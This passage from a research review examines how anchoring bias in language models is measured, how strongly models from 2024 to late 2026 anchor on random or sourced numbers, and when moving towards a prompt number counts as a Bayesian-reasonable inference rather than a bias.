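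This measure is above zero even when the number has no effect, because two random answers from the same model usually differ. Suppose a model says that a pelican weighs 8 kg half the time and 12 kg the other half, whatever the slot machine did. There are four equally likely pairs:

| Without the number | With the number | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.33 |
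| 12 | 12 | 0 |

The average is 0.21, already over the cut-off. The t-test would usually keep this question from counting as anchored, since the increases and decreases cancel out, but it is less likely to do so when the number has a small real effect. If the slot machine sentence raises the share of 12 kg answers from 50 to 70 per cent, the average answer rises by only 8 per cent, from 10 kg to 10.8 kg. With 100 pairs, the t-test would usually detect that rise. The question then counts as anchored with a relative error of 0.225, although the error would be 0.21 if the anchor had no effect.

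This matters most when comparing models, because a model with erratic answers gets a high relative error whether or not it anchors. One remedy is to collect two sets of answers without the number, calculate the relative error between them, and use the result as the baseline.

Relative error also ignores which way the answer moved and how far away the anchor was. It gives increases more weight than decreases, since doubling an answer counts as 1 and halving it counts as 0.5. Huang and colleagues cap the value at 1, which limits the effect of a few enormous answers.

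### Comparing output distributions

Sampling a model 100 times gives a rough picture of its output distribution. Where researchers have access to the model's probabilities, they can skip the sampling and its noise. Valencia-Clavijo takes the 101 answers from 0% to 100%, calculates the probability of each after the prompt, and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. The measure is the change in the expected value, the average answer weighted by probability:

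$$\Delta EV = \sum_{i=0}^{100} i \, p_i^{\text{high}} - \sum_{i=0}^{100} i \, p_i^{\text{low}}$$

The result is in percentage points and keeps its sign, so a shift in the wrong direction is negative. Dividing it by the distance between the anchors gives a version of the anchoring index based on averages instead of medians.

The accompanying significance test is less useful. It compares the logarithms of the 101 probabilities after the high anchor with those after the low one, as if they were separate observations. Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges that they all come from the same model evaluations and treats the p-values only as a diagnostic. Another problem is that the test uses the probabilities before rescaling. If the high anchor made the model slightly more likely to begin its reply with words such as "I think", all 101 answers could become less probable by nearly the same proportion. The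 test would then find a highly significant difference, although the answers' relative probabilities had barely changed.

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, measure how much the whole distribution changes. Their 50 questions come from a collection of human anchoring studies, and each has three versions. For example, one asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, with no anchor, after a slot machine that stopped on 64, or after one that stopped on 79. For each version, they calculate the model's probabilities for the same nine possible answers. The total variation distance between the version without an anchor and a version with one is

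$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| P(y_i \mid \text{control}) - P(y_i \mid \text{anchor}) \right|$$

where $y_i$ is one of the *n* listed answers. This is the share of the probability that has to move from some answers to others to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose a model has three possible answers, 60, 70 and 80, and gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 without an anchor. After an anchor of 80, these become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.4, and half of that is 0.2. The first two rows of the table show this case, and the other two show other ways the model could have responded to the same anchor.

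| | P(60) | P(70) | P(80) | TVD | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | | 70 |
| Moves towards 80 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 73 |
| Moves away from 80 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67 |
| Becomes less certain | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 70 |

The distance is 0.2 in all three cases, but only one of them is anchoring. Total variation distance also doesn't measure how far the probability moves, so moving probability from an answer of 60 to 80 counts the same as moving an equal amount from 70 to 80.

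Owusu and Feldman recognised the problem and used expected values to check the direction separately. Across their six models, 82.5 per cent of the shifts were towards the anchor, and larger distances tended to go with larger changes in the expected value (a correlation of 0.63). On average, these results give the measure reasonable support. The exception was the instruction-tuned Qwen model with low anchors, where exactly half the shifts were towards the anchor. They suggest that in cases like this the distance may reflect general instability.

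They also average the log probability over the tokens in each answer before rescaling, to avoid penalising answers with more tokens. This changes the model's probabilities, flattening the distribution when answers have several tokens. Suppose two answers of two tokens each have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. Rescaled directly, they would get 90 and 10 per cent. Averaging takes their square roots, 0.3 and 0.1, so they get 75 and 25 per cent instead. A model that stores each number as a single token would keep the 90 and 10. Distances are therefore hard to compare between models that split numbers into tokens differently.

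### When the list contains the anchor

The nine answers to the Gandhi question are 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79, which include both anchors. Language models often repeat what has just appeared in their text. If the slot machine stops on 79 and the probability of "79" rises, the model may simply be copying the number without changing how it ranks the other ages. Researchers can check for this by removing both anchors from the list, rescaling the remaining probabilities and recalculating the expected value. If the remaining probability has also shifted towards higher ages, copying does not fully explain the effect.

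The anchors are also the lowest and highest numbers on this list, which creates another problem. Gandhi died at 78, and the average of the nine answers is 73. Suppose a model puts all its probability on 78, and an extra sentence about a slot machine makes it spread that probability evenly over the list, regardless of the number the sentence mentions. Its expected value falls from 78 to 73. That looks like anchoring if the sentence mentioned 64, but like a move away from the anchor if it mentioned 79.

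Valencia-Clavijo's list of every whole percentage is less selective, though it also contains the anchors. Both methods leave out any response that is not on the list. A model might put most of its probability on starting with an explanation, and rescaling would hide how little probability the listed answers had. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) restricts answers even more, to an 11-point percentage scale. If the points are ten apart, 27 and 33 both round to 30, so a shift from one to the other is lost.

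### Controls

The anchoring index can be calculated without asking the question with no anchor, but then it doesn't show how much each anchor moved the answer. For example, the median answer might be 25 with the low anchor and 45 with the high one. If the model would have answered 35 with no anchor, each anchor moved it by 10 points. If it would have answered 44, the low anchor moved it by 19 points and the high anchor by 1. Asking the question with no anchor distinguishes these cases. It also shows whether the model's own estimate lies between the two anchors. Jhang sets the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5, so if the model's estimate is wrong by a factor of three, both anchors will be above it or both below it.

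A test that uses only high anchors can't show whether the number raised the model's estimates or whether any extra sentence would have. Estimates that rise after high anchors and fall after low ones rule out the second explanation, at least when the answer list does not favour one direction.

A further safeguard is a version of the prompt that keeps the extra sentence but drops the number. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies models that grade work, makes a similar comparison. It compares scores given with no background, with wording that presents the work as a revision, and with that wording plus details of an earlier evaluation. In some cases, the revision wording accounts for part of the total shift. The rest cannot be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the longest prompt adds other wording along with the number. In the slot machine test, the equivalent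 sentence could be "The slot machine stopped on three cherries."

A positive control is a case where the researcher expects an effect, so that a null result elsewhere cannot be blamed on a faulty set-up. Valencia-Clavijo uses the original question about African countries as a positive control but leaves it out of the totals, because the experiment may be in the models' training data. Leaving it out is sensible, but the same possibility weakens the control, since a model could reproduce the published pattern from memory in a set-up that would miss anchoring on a new question. An informative anchor on an unfamiliar quantity might be a better control, because it is reasonable to use a figure from a reliable source when the answer is unknown.

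Jhang's experiment presents each question with no anchor, with high and low numbers described as the output of a random-number generator, and with the same numbers described as coming from a reliable reference source. Because the numbers are identical, the difference between the anchoring indices for the two sources isolates the effect of the description. This difference does not measure accuracy. A model that knows the right answer should ignore both sources, so its difference would be zero.

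Several wordings are necessary because a single phrase may affect a particular model in an unusual way. Valencia-Clavijo varies the introduction ("The spinner stopped at", "You saw a wheel display") and repeats the questions with other anchors, such as 15 and 70, always 55 points apart. However, each introduction is paired with a different question, such as one about Asian countries or one about South American countries. If the effect is larger for one pair, the wording and the subject explain it equally well. Using every introduction with every question would separate the two explanations but require more prompts. All five questions also concern shares of United Nations membership, so they are similar to the one that the models may have memorised.

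New questions guard against recall of a published experiment, but a model may still have learned the answers in training. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found a median index of zero for one model on familiar general-knowledge items and at least 0.90 on invented quantities, so the choice of questions can determine the result. Jhang reused 36 of the SynAnchors questions, wrote 24 new ones and tested a small development set first. Three of the six model configurations could already answer too many of the questions, so Jhang treated their anchoring results as descriptive rather than as formal tests. SynAnchors was meant to prevent this problem, but its questions, anchors and true values are now public, and newer models may have been trained on them.

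## How strongly do language models anchor, and when?

A number in the prompt often shifted the answers of models released up to early 2025, in many cases about as far as anchors shift people's answers. The answers of the strongest models of late 2026 barely change when the prompt describes the number as random. The effect depends heavily on how confident a model is before it is given the number, because a confident model's answer shifts little even when it is wrong.

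### Eleven models on SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on their SynAnchors questions, and the share of questions that counted as anchored ranged from 22 to 61 per cent across the models. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The third column is derived from the published percentages, which are consistent with only one number of usable comparison questions for each model.

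| Model | Average index | Usable comparison questions (of 60) | Anchored, comparison format | Anchored, unrelated number | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 2 | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 44 | 48% | 68% | 57% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 29 | 59% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 60 | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 54 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
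| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 26 | 38% | 45% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 60 | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 60 | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 60 | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 60 | 33% | 5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 60 | 32% | 15% | 25% |

Qwen2.5-0.5B is at the top of the range, at 61 per cent, almost entirely because of unrelated numbers. In the comparison format, it gave a usable figure so rarely that only two questions counted towards its score, one anchored and one not. Its average index of 0.50 is therefore close to meaningless.

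With unrelated numbers, the smallest models are clearly anchored most often. The two smallest were anchored on more than 60 per cent of questions, the next five on 29 to 45 per cent, and the last four on 20 per cent or less. Some of this gap may be noise, because erratic answers also raise the relative error. In the comparison format, anchoring follows model size much less closely. Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-4o-mini have the same share of anchored questions, and Mistral-7B has the highest share of all. The pattern is clearer within model families, where the average index falls from 0.62 to 0.39 between the two Llama models and from 0.48 to 0.34 between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

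Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models anchor at least as strongly as people, whose index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. Six of the eleven models do, with four inside the human range and two barely above it. GPT-4o, both reasoning models, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B are below it. The comparison is also rough, because averaging absolute values raises the models' figures and capping each question's index at 1 lowers them. These results support the claim that many of the models anchored about as much as people do, but not that they generally anchored more strongly.

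An average can also hide a pattern that no person shows. DeepSeek-R1's average of 0.28 could come from moving slightly towards every anchor, or from moving almost all the way on a third of the questions and ignoring the anchor on the rest. Both patterns would fit its 32 per cent of anchored questions equally well.

There is some evidence for the second pattern in another model. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an anchoring index of zero on familiar questions and adopted anchors almost completely on invented quantities. The index stayed at zero on familiar questions whether the prompt assigned the model one of two personalities or none, and whether or not it named the anchoring effect. On invented quantities, the index rose slightly when the prompt named the effect. People anchor a good deal on questions where they know something but not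 enough, and the paper argues that the model lacks this middle range.

The six open models that Valencia-Clavijo tested on questions about shares of United Nations membership also mostly moved towards the anchor, but by very different amounts. A model's name and size evidently don't determine how far it will move, so its beliefs before seeing the anchor are worth examining.

### Confidence protects a model, even when it is wrong

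Owusu and Feldman tested whether a model's state before the anchor appears predicts how much the anchor changes its answers. They used six models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The Llama and Qwen families each supplied a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model, which was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 50 questions with two slot-machine numbers per question, giving 600 observations in total.

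They measured the model's certainty and accuracy without the anchor. *Certainty* is the highest probability the model assigns to any of the nine listed answers. *Accuracy* depends on how far the model's expected value is from the true value, as a share of the true value. Gandhi died at 78, so a model that puts 98 per cent on the wrong age is certain but inaccurate, while one that splits its probability evenly between 77 and 79 is uncertain but has an expected value that is exactly right.

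Greater certainty predicted a smaller anchoring effect. In the pooled data, an increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a fall of about 0.04 in total variation distance, the share of probability that the anchor moved (p = 0.001). The fall was about 0.05 in a second analysis that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Accuracy did not detectably improve the prediction once certainty was included (p = 0.48 and p = 0.74).

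The reason is easiest to see with odds. Suppose that the slot machine stops on 79 and that this multiplies the odds of the answer "79" by *k*. If the answer had probability *p* before, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{kp}{1 - p + kp}$$

If *k* is 3, the outcome depends heavily on where the answer started:

| Model's belief without the anchor | P(79) before | P(79) after | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
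| 98% on 78, which is correct | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 98% on 70, which is wrong | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 60% on 78, 40% on 79 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The first two models assign at most 2 per cent probability to 79, so tripling its odds changes their estimates little. The formula does not include the true age, so the anchor moves a model that is sure of the wrong age exactly as far as one that is sure of the right age. It moves the uncertain model in the last row about seven times as far, although that model's initial expected value was within half a year of the true age.

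This arithmetic also limits what the finding can show about how a model works internally. The same shift in the odds moves less probability when one answer dominates, so certainty and total variation distance would be somewhat linked even if anchors shifted the odds equally for every model and question. Testing whether anchors shift the odds less in confident models would require comparing changes in the odds directly. The distinction hardly matters to someone who just wants a stable answer.

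Owusu and Feldman suggest a parallel with people, who also anchor more when they are less confident. They mention the idea that anchoring is a trade-off between uncertainty and computation, as in the early-stopping model of Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues. The parallel in behaviour is reasonable, but it is weak evidence for a shared process, because the odds formula produces the same pattern without any search that could stop early.

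*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) interprets the result as showing that anchoring is a failure of robustness and not simply a lack of factual knowledge. That seems right, although knowledge can still help indirectly. A model is usually confident about a fact that appeared often in its training data, and that confidence makes an anchor less likely to shift its answer. This could explain why larger models did better on SynAnchors even though accuracy has no independent effect.

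The main results also held on a larger set of 99 questions. The separate regressions for the six models, which gave certainty coefficients between −0.017 and −0.084, are weaker evidence. Each regression gave every question its own baseline, and a model has only one certainty value per question, so the baselines can account for everything that certainty might explain. The pooled analyses avoid this problem because models differ in their certainty on the same question. In those analyses, the link with certainty was weak for base models and clearer after post-training.

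A model's certainty could be useful in practice because it can be measured without knowing the right answer. An operator with access to the model's probabilities could flag estimates where no answer is much more probable than the others and check those for anchoring. The remaining estimates could still be wrong, but an irrelevant number is less likely to have changed them much.

### High anchors and low anchors

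Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors changed the models' answers more than low ones in all six models. The difference in probability moved ranged from 0.023 to 0.128 and was statistically significant in four models. The problem with certainty doesn't affect these estimates, since every question has both a high and a low anchor. The gap was widest when the model was moderately certain. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model it persisted even when certainty was above 0.8, though it varied a lot between questions.

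The base and instruction-tuned models also differed in the direction of their shifts. In the base models, at least 92 per cent of shifts went towards the anchor, whether it was high or low. In the instruction-tuned models, 78 to 86 per cent went towards the anchor when it was high, but only 50 to 64 per cent when it was low. At 50 per cent, answers that shifted were as likely to move away from the low anchor as towards it.

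Owusu and Feldman take this to mean that models respond more readily to upward pressure, but the high anchors may also have been more plausible. In the Gandhi question, the anchors are 64 and 79 and the right answer is 78. A model that leans towards 78 has to move one year to reach the high anchor and fourteen to reach the low one, and it probably already gave 79 a decent chance. Total variation distance ignores how far probability moves. The anchors come from experiments on people, and the analysis does not adjust for their distance from the model's own estimate. A better test would place both anchors equally far from that estimate and measure how far the estimate moved as well as how much probability shifted.

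### Models from late 2026

Jhang's experiment is the most recent of these studies and includes several of the strongest models. In the relevant part, Jhang asked each model for a single direct answer to each of 50 questions, after a high or low number that the prompt attributed to an unrelated random-number generator. The model also had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than that number. Jhang tested five models in six configurations, with Gemini 3.8 Flash run at two levels of reasoning effort. The last column comes from 20 estimates made without an anchor on a separate set of development questions.

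| Configuration | Average logarithmic index, random numbers | 95% interval | Answers already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.09 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.18 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.94 to 0.98 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.23 to 2.23 | 15% |

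The first four averages are close to zero and fairly precise. The average for gpt-oss-120b is just as small, but its interval runs from almost complete adoption of the anchor to an equally large shift away from it. Judging by its average, Qwen3-8B seems to have adopted the random numbers almost completely, but its interval includes zero.

These wide intervals follow from the design. The two anchors for a question differ only by a factor of 2.25, and each index depends on one answer per anchor. If a model by chance answers 100 after the low anchor and 200 after the high one, the index is 0.85, and if the answers are swapped, it is −0.85. An interval as wide as Qwen3-8B's implies that on some questions its two answers differed by a factor of more than ten. Its average of 0.95 is a reason to retest the model with more answers per question, but it shouldn't count as a measurement of how strongly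 the model anchors.

Jhang had planned formal tests of whether the index was above zero, but dropped them for GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash because these models could already recall too many of the answers. A model that can recall that a tower is 300 metres tall will probably answer 300 after either anchor. Its index will then be zero even if a random number would easily sway it on an unfamiliar question, so the test would measure recall instead of anchoring. Jhang fixed the screening rule before collecting the main data, so the decision did not depend on the main results. Qwen3-8B served only as a descriptive benchmark.

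The remaining two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant effect (p = 0.32 and p = 0.44). Sonnet's result is more informative because its interval ends just below 0.10, which Jhang had set as the smallest index worth caring about, although Jhang warns against treating a null result as proof of no effect. The gpt-oss-120b data are compatible with a very wide range of effects.

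Knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the low figures of the two strongest models. When the prompt attributed the same numbers to a reliable reference source, the average index was 0.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.49 for Sonnet. Their answers could evidently move, so the label "random" must have been part of the reason they moved so little. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, the index was only 0.01 even with the reliable source, so its stability after random numbers could just mean that it knew the answers.

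Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the stronger GPT models of the time moved consistently towards figures that the prompt presented as expert opinion. This is consistent with more capable models anchoring less on random figures, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet responded strongly to an expert's figure and weakly to a random one.

### Size, reasoning and certainty

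Of the three proposed influences, certainty has the most direct support. It predicted the size of the anchoring effect across questions and models in Owusu and Feldman's data, and it is the natural explanation for gpt-oss-120b's opposite results on familiar and invented quantities. But none of these studies changed a model's certainty while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence is correlational.

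Within each model family tested on SynAnchors, larger models anchored less. But they also know more, and none of the experiments compared models of different sizes on questions about which they were equally uncertain. Larger models may anchor less only because they know more and are more confident.

The evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring is weaker than the SynAnchors ranking suggests. The two reasoning models in that ranking are also very large, and Huang and colleagues did not test them with reasoning switched off. Owusu and Feldman's distilled models had learned to reason in writing, but the experiment scored the listed answers immediately after the question, so the models could not reason first. In Jhang's study, Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, but it was also the smallest model and could answer the fewest questions correctly. The closest to a clean comparison is Gemini 3.8 Flash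 at low and high reasoning effort. Average anchoring hardly differs between the two settings, but it is so near zero in both that extra reasoning could hardly reduce it.

GPT-4o's 0.34 and GPT-6.1 Sol's −0.03 come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show that anchoring has nearly disappeared. The prompt in SynAnchors' comparison format doesn't explain where the number came from, so a model could take it as a hint, whereas Jhang told models it was random. Huang and colleagues also averaged absolute values, which cannot fall below zero, while Jhang kept the sign. Finally, 30 of Jhang's 50 questions come from SynAnchors, which had been public for some time when the newer models were tested, so those models may have seen the questions in training.

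The same caution applies to comparing Qwen2.5-7B's anchoring index of 0.46 with Qwen3-8B's 0.95. The first averages capped values from up to 100 answers per anchor, while the second is uncapped and uses one answer per anchor, so the figures do not show that the newer model is twice as susceptible. Owusu and Feldman's total variation distances are not anchoring indices, so they cannot be compared with either figure.

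*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses anchoring to illustrate how choices like these can lead researchers to different conclusions. It combined nine models with three kinds of system prompt, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of introducing the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 versions of what a reader might take to be one experiment, each with its own anchoring index. To show convincingly that newer models anchor less, researchers would need to test old and new models on the same versions, using questions that none of the models can already answer.

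## When is moving towards a number in the prompt a mistake?

Moving towards a number is a mistake if the number carries no information about the answer, or if the estimate moves further than the information justifies. The anchoring index measures only how far estimates moved, so the same score could reflect an error or sensible use of a hint. To call the movement a bias, a researcher also needs to know how far the estimates should have moved.

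### Why a number is usually a hint

If a colleague asks whether a bridge repair will cost more than £2 million, they have probably seen a quote or a budget, so the question is some evidence about the cost. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) trace such inferences to the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of cooperative conversation, one of which is that speakers should give only relevant information.

Listeners stop assuming that a number is informative when they have reason to doubt it. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found that people inferred a figure's precision from its units (for example, a period given as "52 weeks") only if the speaker seemed knowledgeable and trustworthy. Psychologists who don't want participants in anchoring experiments to take the anchor as a hint therefore tell them that a randomising device chose it, as Mussweiler and colleagues describe.

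Many tests of language models, including the comparison format of SynAnchors, don't check whether moving towards the anchor is a mistake. The anchors in SynAnchors are always within a factor of two of the correct answer, so they are also good hints. A model whose own guess was ten times too high would become far more accurate by adopting either anchor, but the test would count it as strongly anchored.

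### How far a sound estimate should move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the right amount of movement. Suppose someone estimates a river's length at *m*, with a typical error of *σ*, and a source then gives the figure *a*, with a typical error of *τ*. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best combined estimate is

$$\hat{x} = (1 - w)\,m + w\,a, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

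The weight *w* is the share of the distance to the anchor that the estimate should cover. Because *w* is the same for high and low anchors, it is also a perfect reasoner's anchoring index. The table shows the best estimate, with *w* in brackets, for someone who starts at 2,000 km and then sees the figure 3,000 km.

| Typical error of own estimate | Source with a typical error of 200 km | Source with a typical error of 600 km | Random number |
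|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 2,200 (0.20) | 2,027 (0.03) | 2,000 (0) |
| 200 km | 2,500 (0.50) | 2,100 (0.10) | 2,000 (0) |
| 600 km | 2,900 (0.90) | 2,500 (0.50) | 2,000 (0) |

The less certain a person is of their own estimate, the further they should move towards a number from either real source. An anchoring index of 0.5, in the middle of the usual human range, is exactly right for someone whose own estimate is as uncertain as the source's figure.

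A random number shouldn't change an estimate, however little the person knows. Owusu and Feldman found that confident models resist anchors, which only partly fits the Bayesian account. Their anchors came from a slot machine, so the uncertain models shouldn't have moved towards them either.

One defence is that a reasoner may doubt that the number is random. Someone with a typical error of 600 km might think there is a one-in-ten chance that the "random" figure came from the better source. If the figure itself gives no clue to its source, that person should move by a tenth of 900 km, or 90 km. A small shift towards a supposedly random number can therefore be reasonable, but a large one is hard to justify.

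An absurd figure can also be reason for doubt, even when it comes from a trusted source. *A Rational Account of Anchor Effects in Hindsight Bias* applies this idea to memory. People who learn the right answer tend to remember their earlier estimate as closer to that answer than it really was, but experiments found this only when the answer seemed plausible to them. A Bayesian model that treats the answer as new evidence about the forgotten estimate reproduces the pattern.

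This defence of anchoring is separate from the early-stopping defence made by Lieder et al., in *Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring*.

### Familiar facts and invented quantities

The Bayesian account predicts that a model will move only a little towards a number in the prompt when it can answer the question, and a lot when it knows nothing about the subject. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* includes questions close to both extremes, some about familiar quantities and others about invented quantities for made-up commodities. These questions are part of PsyAgentBench, Joy Bose's set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models.

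Named prompts presented the task as a study of anchoring bias with the model as a participant, while unnamed prompts presented it as routine estimation. One personality was warm and cooperative, and the other was sceptical and independent-minded. The table gives gpt-oss-120b's median anchoring index for each of the twelve combinations, each with 150 to 160 scored items.

| Questions | Prompt | Sceptical | No personality | Cooperative |
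|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Unnamed | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Familiar | Named | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Invented | Unnamed | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.955 |
| Invented | Named | 0.980 | 1.010 | 1.005 |

For comparison, Bose puts the human index at about 0.49.

The result for the invented quantities can be read in two ways. One is that the model copies mechanically, repeating whatever number is in the prompt when it has no answer of its own. Bose described the result this way in earlier drafts, and this reading fits the finding that naming the experiment made little difference.

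The other reading, to which Bose gives equal weight, is that the model made rational use of the only information it had. For a commodity that nobody has heard of, *σ* is very large, so *w* is close to 1 for any source with some credibility. A person asked whether a kilo of an unknown mineral costs more or less than $40 would probably also guess something near $40.

Both readings predict an index near 0 for known facts and near 1 for invented ones, so the medians don't distinguish between them. In 3 to 4 per cent of invented items, however, the model's estimate was many orders of magnitude higher than an implausibly small anchor. This is slight evidence that the model sometimes takes an anchor's plausibility into account, because a program that only copied would have returned the small number, though estimates that far from the anchor are not obviously sound either.

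A better test would keep the invented commodities but tell the model that a random-number generator produced the anchors. A model that reasons soundly would then give about the same estimate after a high anchor as after a low one, whereas a model that just copies would still repeat each anchor.

### Could the model have memorised the experiment?

Contamination is a particular problem for psychological tests because textbooks describe both the procedure and the expected result. A model could reproduce the result from memory, or it could recognise the experiment and behave as participants are supposed to. Bose used invented items to check for the first and named prompts to check for the second.

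The method worked well on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines. With no assigned personality, gpt-oss-120b never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but followed the group 83.3 per cent of the time on the textbook version when the prompt named it. Llama 3.3 70B followed the group 46.2 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment and the model had the cooperative personality. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols, that rate fell to 3.8 per cent, as we would expect if the model was recalling a famous experiment.

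Anchoring showed the opposite pattern. The effect appeared only on the invented material, where it was nearly complete without a name in the prompt. If gpt-oss-120b had been reproducing published human results, its index on the familiar questions should have been near 0.49, but it was 0. Simple recall of those results also doesn't explain the figures for the invented items, which were about twice as high as 0.49.

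However, the invented items are harder to interpret here than in the conformity experiment. A model can work out the right answer to a line or symbol question from the prompt, so replacing the lines mainly changes how familiar the task is. Replacing a real quantity with an invented one also removes any knowledge the model had of the answer. The gap between 0 and 0.95 therefore can't measure contamination. The zeros themselves probably depend on memory, because the model could recall the facts.

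A broader kind of contamination is also possible. The model may have learned from descriptions of anchoring studies that answers follow the anchor, and it could apply that pattern to new material. The form of the question might trigger the pattern even if the prompt doesn't mention anchoring. Mislabeling the task, for example by calling a conformity test an anchoring study, would be one way to check, but Bose has not yet done this. No one can rule out that the training data contained items similar to the invented ones, either.

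### The same number from two sources

Jhang's experiment varied the anchor's credibility directly by attributing the same numbers to either a random-number generator or a reliable reference source. The table shows the average logarithmic anchoring index for the four configurations with reasonably precise results.

| Configuration | Random generator | Reliable source | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
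| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |

For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, the intervals for the difference were more than two units wide, so those results are weak evidence either way. The comparisons in the table are also descriptive, because Jhang's screening rules removed them from the list of formal tests.

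Even so, the first two rows are good evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet weren't copying mechanically. A program that copied any number it saw would have about the same index for both sources. These two models weighted the number according to the description, as a sound reasoner would.

We can't tell whether the models gave the reliable source the right weight. An index of zero would have been ideal for a model that was certain of the answer, but one that only half remembers a figure may do well to defer to a reference work. The phrase "reliable reference source" doesn't specify how often the source is wrong or by how much, so there is no correct index to compare with 0.43.

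The screening results suggest that the models deferred even on some questions they could have answered. Without an anchor, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 80 per cent of the screening questions correctly. If the main questions were about as easy, and the model had fully adopted the anchors on the 20 per cent it couldn't answer and ignored them on the rest, its index would have been about 0.20. The same calculation for Sonnet, which got 70 per cent right, gives 0.30. Both models moved considerably further towards the anchors than that.

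Wording has a similar but smaller effect on ordinary statements. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models a new piece of information that made a hypothesis more or less likely, introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 configurations, the models' probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less after the second wording. Discounting hearsay is sensible, but the data specify only the direction each probability should move, so Jhang makes no claim about whether the discount was the right size. In several configurations, the second wording also led to more shifts in the wrong direction, which discounting alone would not produce.

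### Varying knowledge and reliability together

To separate bias from sound inference, an experiment needs to vary both how much the model knows and how reliable the source is, each in several steps. As the river table shows, a sound reasoner's index would rise as knowledge falls, rise as reliability improves, and stay at zero for random numbers. If a model copies the number whenever it is unsure, its index would change with knowledge but not with reliability. Bose notes that PsyAgentBench could include questions with graded knowledge, but these have not yet been run.

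The closest existing experiment used multiple-choice questions. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to exam questions with four options and declared how often the source was right. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, Bayes' rule says that the log-odds of the suggested answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all the others) should change by

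$$\Delta = \ln\left(\frac{3r}{1-r}\right)$$

At *r* = 25 per cent, the source is no more accurate than guessing, so its suggestion should not change the probability of the suggested answer. Below 25 per cent, the suggestion is evidence against that answer and should lower its probability.

The two small models in this test, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, moved towards the suggested answer on average even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25 per cent or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should have increased the shift by 5.89 units, but it increased the shift by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. The models could move away from an answer, and did when a professor said it was wrong, but they made little use of the stated accuracy.

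In a separate part of the study, Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to "my dog". The average shift was at least 2 units in both models, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25 to about 71 per cent.

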